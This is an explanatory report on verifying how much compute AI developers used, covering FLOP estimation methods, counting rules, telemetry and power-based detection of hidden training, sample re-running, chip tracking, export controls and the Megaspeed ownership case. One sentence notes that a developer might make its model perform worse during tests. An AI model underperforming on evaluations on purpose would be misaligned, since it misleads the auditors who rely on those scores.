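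An auditor can make a third estimate from energy records by dividing the electricity used for training by the power each chip needs, then applying the hardware formula to the resulting chip-hours. Suppose each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The Llama example would then use about 43 million kilowatt-hours. An auditor who knew only the electricity total would calculate 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP if they assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or 3.8 × 10^25 if they assumed 1.6.

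This estimate could expose a developer that had left out many chip hours, but not the false utilisation rate in the example above, because the auditor still has to enter that rate separately. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document "known or estimated" energy consumption, and a developer may have estimated it from the same chip hours that the auditor wants to check. A meter reading is more independent, though it usually covers everything in the building, including chips not used for the model.

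### Which operations count

Even with perfect records, an auditor needs a rule for which compute to count. This rule mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Pre-training is the long initial phase in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Developers now also spend significant compute on later training and on other models that help with it.

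Recomputation is the easiest activity to exclude in principle. Chips have limited memory, so developers often delete intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. The European Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also allows this in its *Issue Brief*, because the operations save memory without making the model more capable. But the chips' activity counters include them. If a developer recalculates the whole prediction step, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six. The counters would then show 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with a correct total of 8.4 × 10^24, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

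Discarded runs are harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the compute used on versions of a model that a developer tried and abandoned, much as the European Commission excludes exploratory experiments. An auditor would have to establish that the developer really abandoned the run and took only knowledge from it, meaning that no later model started from its weights or trained on private data it produced.

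Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, needs its own calculation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the model predicts the token without updating its parameters. A model with 1 trillion active parameters that generates 1 trillion tokens uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European Commission's rule on discarded samples, all of this compute counts toward the training total if the data stay private.

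The model that generates the data is often a teacher, a more capable model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. This is called distillation. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also exclude it if the teacher stays fixed while the smaller model learns. They count the compute the teacher uses during distillation only when the teacher produces material specific to the model being trained.

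The hypothetical model below has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, some of them generated by a teacher model. The same developer trained the teacher and kept the generated data private, but could reuse it for other models.

| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 8.4 × 10^24 | Included | Included | Included |
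| Recomputation | 2.8 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Discarded runs | 3 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating the data | 2 × 10^24 | Included | No specific rule | Excluded |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Excluded | No specific rule | Excluded |

The Commission's rule gives 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The rule proposed by Erben and colleagues gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum's principles don't address synthetic data, so the total under them depends on how the developer interprets that omission. Including the teacher model's training compute under the Commission's rule would raise the total to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

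Casper and colleagues, who propose seven principles for this kind of accounting, seem to favour a broader count than the Commission on this point, judging by their criticism of the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3. A smaller model can gain much of its ability from its teacher, so excluding the teacher's compute can make a very capable model seem to have needed little compute to train. Excluding it also gives developers a reason to put most of their compute into a teacher that they never release. But one teacher may help to train dozens of models, and counting its full training compute for each would make small models seem to have used enormous amounts of compute. A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher may also be unable to find out how much compute went into it.

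This difficulty also affects synthetic data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and does not limit this to data the developer generated itself. If a contractor generated the data, the developer needs the contractor's records to calculate its own total, and an auditor who looked only at the developer's chips would miss that compute. Erben and colleagues argue that the rules should not distinguish between companies that generate such data and those that buy it.

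Publishing the data can lower a developer's total. The European Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The developer in the example could therefore publish its 1 trillion generated tokens and reduce its total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^24 without changing the model's capabilities. Giving competitors the data might cost more than complying with the law, so probably few developers would publish it only to avoid a notification.

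Rules also differ for models that combine existing ones. Suppose a developer merges three separately trained models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the European Commission's rule, the total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would also count all three if the developer then trained the combined model further. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models adds less capability than their total compute suggests. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, although they know of no evidence that this is common.

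Small omissions can also matter. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20%. If a developer left 19% out of a total of 1.2 × 10^25, it would declare 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. A regulator that adopts such an allowance should therefore limit it to models well away from the threshold.

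Each exclusion makes the hardware estimate harder to use. Chip records show that a cluster was busy but may not show which operations were recomputation or which runs the developer later discarded. When two jobs share a chip, the standard utilisation measure cannot separate them. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, although their own rules contain several exclusions. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports. If a developer listed each activity and its compute separately, as in the table, an auditor could calculate the total under any of the rules.

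### Working backwards from benchmark scores

An auditor who has no access to a developer's records can still test the model. For a given training method, models trained with more compute are generally better at predicting unseen text, and this ability helps to predict their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the auditor measure the model's scores, find older models with similar scores and known training compute, and infer roughly how much compute was used to train the new model. The method needs no confidential information and can also help to find undeclared models.

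The main weakness of estimating compute from a model's performance is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given score halved every year, a new model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could match a two-year-old model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor using the older model for comparison would suspect an honest developer of hiding three quarters of its compute. To correct for this, the auditor would have to know the current rate of improvement, but measuring it on the largest models is prohibitively expensive. A dishonest developer could also explain away a suspicious score by claiming to have found a more efficient method.

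Specialised training can further weaken the relationship between compute and benchmark scores. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which further training on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original compute. An auditor should therefore use a broad set of benchmarks, since compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one of them. A developer can still raise scores without further training by letting the model do more computation for each answer.

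A developer might also make its model perform worse during tests, or submit a weaker version than the one it sells. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that the developer used little training compute. High scores are harder to fake if the auditor writes new questions and keeps them secret.

The method is most useful for spot checks on models whose declared compute is far below a threshold. Suppose a developer declares 10^23 FLOP for a model that performs as well as others trained with 3 × 10^25. If the compute needed for a given score halved every year, this 300-fold gap would represent more than eight years of progress. The auditor would have good reason to ask for the training records, but should first find out whether the model was distilled from a teacher model. Distillation might explain much of the gap, and under the European Commission's rule the developer could leave the teacher's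 training out of its declaration.

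## Checking what a data centre's chips were used for

A developer can make false figures agree with one another, so an auditor also needs evidence from the chips or from the company that runs them. Compute providers already collect some of this evidence when they count chips and hours to bill customers, and when they monitor load, power and temperature to find faults. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed using providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

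### What compute providers already record

Billing records can be used to calculate the most computation a customer could have used. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could have used at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. With 10,000 chips, the customer could have passed the threshold, so the provider would need to know whether the customer was training a model.

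Monitoring data can help to show what a data centre's chips were used for. Nvidia's chips report their load, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and the rate at which data enter and leave. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such measurements once a second without noticeably slowing the job. The measurements contain no model weights, training data or code, so customers have less reason to object to them than to an inspection of their files.

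Training and inference (running a finished model to answer users) use power differently. Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text, because it also has to adjust the model. The chips in a large training run also work in step, so their power peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the maximum power rating unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

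Some customers rent a virtual machine, a software-defined share of the hardware, instead of a whole machine. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), this hides low-level measurements and prevents providers from attributing computing to a particular customer. This limitation probably matters less for very large training runs, whose developers normally rent whole machines.

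### How accurately software recognises training

Rahman and Tajdari used the nine measurements to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort workloads. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine Nvidia chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

Even this error rate could be a burden for a large provider. Suppose it checks 1,000 jobs, ten of which are hidden training runs. It would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 innocent jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. It could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more hidden training runs.

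A customer that wants to hide training will try to make it look like something else. Until 2026, nobody had systematically tested classifiers against such customers. Rahman and Tajdari did so in five rounds, each time devising new disguises and then retraining the classifier to recognise them. They tested it on 20 families of disguise, each of which was new to the classifier when tested. It detected 95.2% of the disguised training on average when the disguise did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, but between 43% and 87% when it did. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every case of it in their tests. A regulator should therefore collect examples of new disguises and keep its current classifier secret.

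These results assume that the measurements are genuine. A cloud customer normally cannot alter them, but a company that owns its chips controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that their classifier had not seen. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier had no examples of the disguise being tested, but it still detected at least 99% of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the moment when training updates the model.

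An auditor may only be able to meter a whole building's electricity use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in this total. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, typically about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the building's electricity use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day, so they also combined results over a whole day. This detected at least 87% of the best-hidden runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long run. Other repetitive work can produce a similar rhythm, and they have not yet tested the method in a real data centre.

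To check a declaration, it may be more useful to ask whether the chip did the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 chip drew during each declared kind of work, then looked for departures from those recordings. The method caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms on a busy chip.

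An alarm under this method means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless calculation. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while the auditor is making the original recordings, the monitor may later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and periodically test the monitor with known training.

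All of these tests were small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and the two studies with current probes used one. Large training runs may be easier to recognise because the chips exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. But nobody has yet shown how often a classifier would raise false alarms in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and many customers.

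### Developers with their own chips or several providers

Some large developers own their data centres or belong to a group that also rents out computing. The provider's records are then the developer's own, and an invoice may be only an entry in the group's internal accounts. A regulator could still ask for these records, but would need outside sensors or inspections to check them independently.

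A developer could also divide its training among providers so that each handles less than the threshold amount. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that providers can detect this, but detection works only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. Someone must then combine the providers' records and establish that the customers are acting for the same developer.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips could also limit divided training, because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. Chips that answer users mostly send short texts, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting these connections in data centres that claim to do only inference. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They expect this to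 need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The method remains a proposal, and it would not help with a data centre that has permission to train some models.

### Compute accounting

A classifier examines one workload at a time. Compute accounting checks whether all the verified workloads together explain what the chips could have done. An auditor would proceed as follows:

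1. Count the chips and calculate how much computing they could have done in the period.
2. Obtain a list of every workload from the operator, with the chips and hours each one used.
3. Check the workloads on the list, or a random sample of them.
4. Subtract the verified work from the total.
5. Compare the remainder with the amount of computing that would break the rule.

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they achieve 40% of that speed on average. In 30 days they can do:

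50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator cannot explain 10% of this computing, the unexplained part is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP a month, which would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in two months. To rule out a hidden run of that size over a four-month period, the auditor would have to account for more than 95% of the computing. Accounting for a little over half would be enough to rule out a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

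The unexplained hours are an upper limit on hidden work, because some chips may have been idle for lack of customers or while awaiting repair. An auditor who treated every unexplained hour as a violation would accuse many honest operators.

The calculation also depends on how efficiently a hidden job could run. If it achieved 50% of peak speed instead of 40%, the unexplained tenth of the chips' time would be enough to pass the EU threshold in about 46 days. An operator could also exaggerate how long a genuine workload took to hide other work. To detect this, the auditor must estimate how fast the workload should have run on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem.

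### How far a power meter narrows the gap

Every operation uses energy, so an auditor could try to use a power meter to set an upper limit on how much hidden work was possible. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. If the auditor has confirmed that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules.

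They calculate the most hidden work that a meter reading cannot exclude, as a share β of the chip's capacity for declared work:

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × g

- h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation
- r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation
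- b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses for anything other than calculation
- g is the peak speed for hidden work divided by the peak speed for declared work

Hidden work has to fit within both the unexplained energy and the unused time. More declared work makes the energy harder to explain precisely but leaves less time for anything else, so the worst case for the auditor is an intermediate amount of declared work. With r_hidden at 0.51 picojoules, b at about 0.26 and g at 2, the worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. β is then 1.16, meaning the auditor cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast.

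This limit is probably too pessimistic, since it combines extreme values that may never occur together. In a practical test, however, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity. If the auditor knows the chip's clock speed and can re-run the declared work and measure its energy, the limit falls to 34%, but no method of establishing the clock speed independently is ready for use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's other power use, the limit falls to 5.9%.

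The 50,000 chips in the example have a combined peak capacity of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a month. Even 5.9% of that could be enough for hidden work to pass the EU threshold in about 40 days. Nobody has shown that the 5.9% figure applies to these chips. Kimpson and colleagues measured only A100s and did not calculate a limit for a whole data centre.

### Re-running random samples

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between snapshots. The auditor picks some intervals at random and, for each one, reruns the training from the earlier snapshot to check whether it leads to the later one. The developer must commit to its records before it learns which intervals the auditor has chosen. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 proposal by Shavit for this method.

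If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false and an auditor checks 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is about 95%. This assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the probability falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to return to 95%.

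The auditor can base the sample size on the smallest amount of false work that would matter. In the accounting example, to hide a run above the EU threshold within two months, an operator would have to falsify the entries for about 10% of the computing. If the auditor divides the listed work into segments of equal compute, 29 perfect checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

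Re-running a sample of segments can be fairly cheap compared with the original training. If a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, 300 of them amount to 3% of the total. An auditor with 1,000 of the chips in the example could repeat them in about nine days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost around $420,000, compared with about $14 million for the whole run. The developer would also have to store the snapshots, and 10,000 snapshots of a model with 405 billion parameters in a 16-bit format would take up at least 8 petabytes.

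The auditor also needs somewhere to repeat the training without exposing the model to theft. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters whose security both sides can inspect, but these do not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart say rival states would find this requirement hard to meet. A national regulator would probably find it easier because it could use secure premises at the developer's site.

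Two honest runs of the same job may not give identical results, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer may try to stay within the tolerance. Detecting code and data designed to deceive such checks is another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Re-running also doesn't reveal jobs missing from the operator's list, so the auditor still needs compute accounting to find them.

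### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, describe six sets of methods that states could combine. They call each set a layer. A complete layer would have to establish four things:

- the declared workloads ran as described
- those workloads complied with the rules
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there were no large undeclared data centres

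The overall system is only about as strong as its weakest answer to these questions, because a state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected. The proposals cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Basic features on sale; sufficiently secure versions only proposed |
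| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Proposed |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total use, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Prototypes on single chips; simulations of data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | In use in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | In use in other fields |
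| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | In use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. A training run on thousands of chips involves many employees, and any of them might report it. But a developer could give most of them a false explanation, or a government could threaten them. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

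Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 94% chance. But a government that can silence employees may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Physical sensors and network taps may also depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", which seems more accurate for the equipment than for the institutions that would run it.

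### Chip logs and cryptographic proofs

Chips could record their own activity in a log that their owner cannot alter. This would require secure boot, which prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software could save occasional traces of the chip's memory and sign them with a secret key stored in the hardware. An auditor would then compare the traces with the declared workload.

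Another feature, Confidential Computing, could protect trade secrets during the comparison. It lets the developer and auditor agree on a program that examines encrypted data and releases only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. Such evaluations are easier than checking months of training.

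Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false logs. Replacing every insecure chip would be expensive, so researchers have proposed attaching a secure processor to existing ones. The processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared workload, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their study of power meters that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's measurements still did not exist.

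Cryptographic proofs would reduce the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a certain training procedure produced its model while keeping the weights and data secret.

Researchers have published protocols for proving training, but these need the developer's cooperation. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a developer can easily pass some proofs of inference with a "hollow" model. Other schemes prove that a machine did at least a certain amount of useful work, but a developer accused of using too much compute needs to show that it did no more than it declared. Even a perfect proof of one training run would not show what other chips were doing at the time, so the auditor would still need a complete list of chips.

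### Looking for undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide completely. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. Electricity records, satellite images and public documents might reveal a data centre of that size. But factories also use a lot of power, and a satellite image may show a new building but not what is inside. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers.

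Dividing the chips among smaller sites would make the search harder. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would use about 7 megawatts per site, and improvements in long-distance training could allow them to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

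Inspectors would first use sales records and declarations to establish how many chips exist and who holds them. They would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Remote checks of a chip's location would need less access but better security.

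The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose manufacturers have delivered one million chips to a country, and inspectors can find 99% of them. At 40% utilisation, the missing 10,000 could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, enough to reach the EU threshold. Some of the missing chips may have broken or gone to other countries, so owners would need to keep records of scrapped and resold chips. Chips sold before tracking began would be the hardest to account for, because their owners may have kept no such records.

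## Finding who stands behind a compute customer

Even if inspectors found every chip in a country, they would still need to find out who was using them. Compute providers are often the first able to tell them, because customers have to open an account and pay. Know-your-customer rules require a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Banks have long carried out such checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require them of companies that rent out AI chips.

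### How the check would work

Under the proposal, the government would set a compute threshold high enough to leave out customers who are not training leading models, and would revise it as models change. When a customer reached the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity and ownership, keep records, and report to the government anyone who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to take back once it has been sold.

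Checking only identity and ownership would not reveal the laboratory behind the ten-person company in the earlier example, because the laboratory owned no shares in it. The provider would also have to ask who was paying the rent and whose engineers were logging in.

The proposal also depends on the provider, which loses income if it turns a customer away. A provider might even have been set up to get chips for somebody else. In that case the chip seller has to check both the provider and its customers. Checking the customers is much harder because the seller has no contract with them.

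### The unfinished US rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers under false names. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would verify foreign customers' identities and record their sources of payment and the internet addresses they used. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

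The Commerce Department published a proposed rule under Executive Order 14110 and President Trump's 2021 order on 29 January 2024 (reproduced by Justia, 2024). According to the National Law Review, the rule would have required providers to check whether a customer's beneficial owners were foreign and verify their identities. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025.

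Members of Congress have proposed bills on related problems. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's blog post, the House passed it 369 to 22, but it had not become law by November 2026. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location.

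The US government has written know-your-customer checks into export licences. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Renting chips in a third country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement predates later changes to the rules. But for several years it was much less clear whether a Chinese company needed permission to rent the same chips in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider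 sent no goods, software or technology to the user.

BIS changed its policy with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to restricted companies, meaning those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

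BIS measures the limit in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, so *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit of 12 million. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A restricted company just under the limit would therefore find it hard to train a model above that threshold.

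Data centres that share computing or workloads count together toward the limit. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten sites would therefore exceed it only if BIS treated the sites as linked.

The seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This partly solves the problem of unwilling providers, because a provider that keeps its customers' names secret may be unable to buy more chips. But the seller still relies mainly on what the provider reports, and it earns money from the sale.

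The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have complemented it by requiring US providers to identify foreign customers. While that proposal remains unfinished, a seller may have to investigate the customers of a data centre in Johor more thoroughly than a provider in Texas has to investigate its own.

### Companies with listed owners

US export controls also restrict sales to named companies. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to obtain US goods and technology. In the past, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying because the law treated it as a separate company. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, often called the 50% rule, would end this by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

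The 50% rule adds up the stakes that different listed parties hold in a company. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), a company is covered because two listed companies own 30% and 20% of it. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both A and B are covered, although the listed company's indirect share of B is only a quarter. If the listed company owns 49% of A and A owns all of B, neither is covered.

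The rule does not apply automatically to a company that a listed party controls but does not own, even if that party can appoint most of the board. BIS advises sellers to be cautious in such cases and to investigate further if there are signs of control, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025). Sellers who know that a listed party holds a stake must also find out the percentage.

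The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again. Sellers must still follow the separate licensing rules for companies with a Chinese parent.

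### Megaspeed's owners and managers

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how little an ownership record can reveal. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it have been announced.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a subsidiary of a Chinese games developer. In March 2023 a shell company in the British Virgin Islands bought it, and it took its present name. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that its sole shareholder is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. Both companies list the same two officers, a director and a company secretary, who are Singapore citizens. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that Swiftdata's director is based in China. Both could be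 true, since a Singapore citizen can live in China.

Neither account identifies Swiftdata's own shareholders. A seller that checked Megaspeed's ownership would have found Swiftdata, a company with the same two officers, and would then have had to find out who owned Swiftdata. The 50% rule would not have helped, because Swiftdata was not on the Entity List until November 2026.

The register also did not reliably show who ran the company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who became managing director in March 2023, gave up her directorship that November, but US and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive when they visited in June 2025. Megaspeed says she officially left in August 2025. The filings may have been accurate, because a chief executive does not have to sit on the board. But an auditor who read only the list of directors would have missed the most important manager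 for almost two years.

Singapore's government has since described her as a former chief executive, chair and one of the company's main controllers. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, police found that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role and issued a stern warning, but did not have enough evidence that she had made false statements when the company bought servers. This is the clearest official finding in the case that concerns a false statement about who controlled a compute provider, though a warning is not a conviction.

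### Where the money came from

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, and it lost $20 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that revenue would pay for about 17,000 chips rented all year. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, $3 billion would buy 75,000. The two figures may differ because the chips arrived late in the year, customers paid less, or some of the chips were not available to rent.

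Megaspeed's cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. If the company had paid cash for billions of dollars' worth of equipment for its own use, the spending should appear there. It may have bought on credit, or a lender may have paid the supplier directly. The accounts may also have treated the chips as stock for resale, which would appear under operating activities. A company that rents out computing would normally record its chips as equipment, so an auditor would want to find an explanation in the notes to the accounts.

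Part of the funding came from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), but the size of the loan is unknown. Business Today notes that public information does not establish whether Alibaba owned any of Megaspeed or controlled its operations.

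A secured loan gives the lender a claim on the business if the borrower fails to repay, but it does not make the lender an owner. Banks often lend to data centres on similar terms. An auditor would learn little from a loan of $50 million, but a loan of $2 billion would make Alibaba the main source of money for the chips. In either case, the auditor would next look for an agreement that gave Alibaba computing time, because a lender that also uses the chips has a very different role from one that only collects interest.

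### Where the chips went

CBS News reports that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia equipment over three years. US investigators say that Alice Huang used her contacts and a series of shell companies to gain access to 240,000 restricted chips. Together, these figures imply $20,000 per chip, well below the price assumed above, so they may not describe the same purchases.

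At 1.4 kilowatts each, 240,000 chips would need about 340 megawatts. An auditor could compare this with the power that Megaspeed rents at its data centres. If the contracts covered only 100 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be in storage, switched off or somewhere else.

Press reports describe a 2024 inspection at which Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. The chips could have been stored until a data centre opened or until they could be shipped to China, and an inspector could not tell which from a single visit. A second visit would be more informative if the inspector had recorded the serial numbers on the first.

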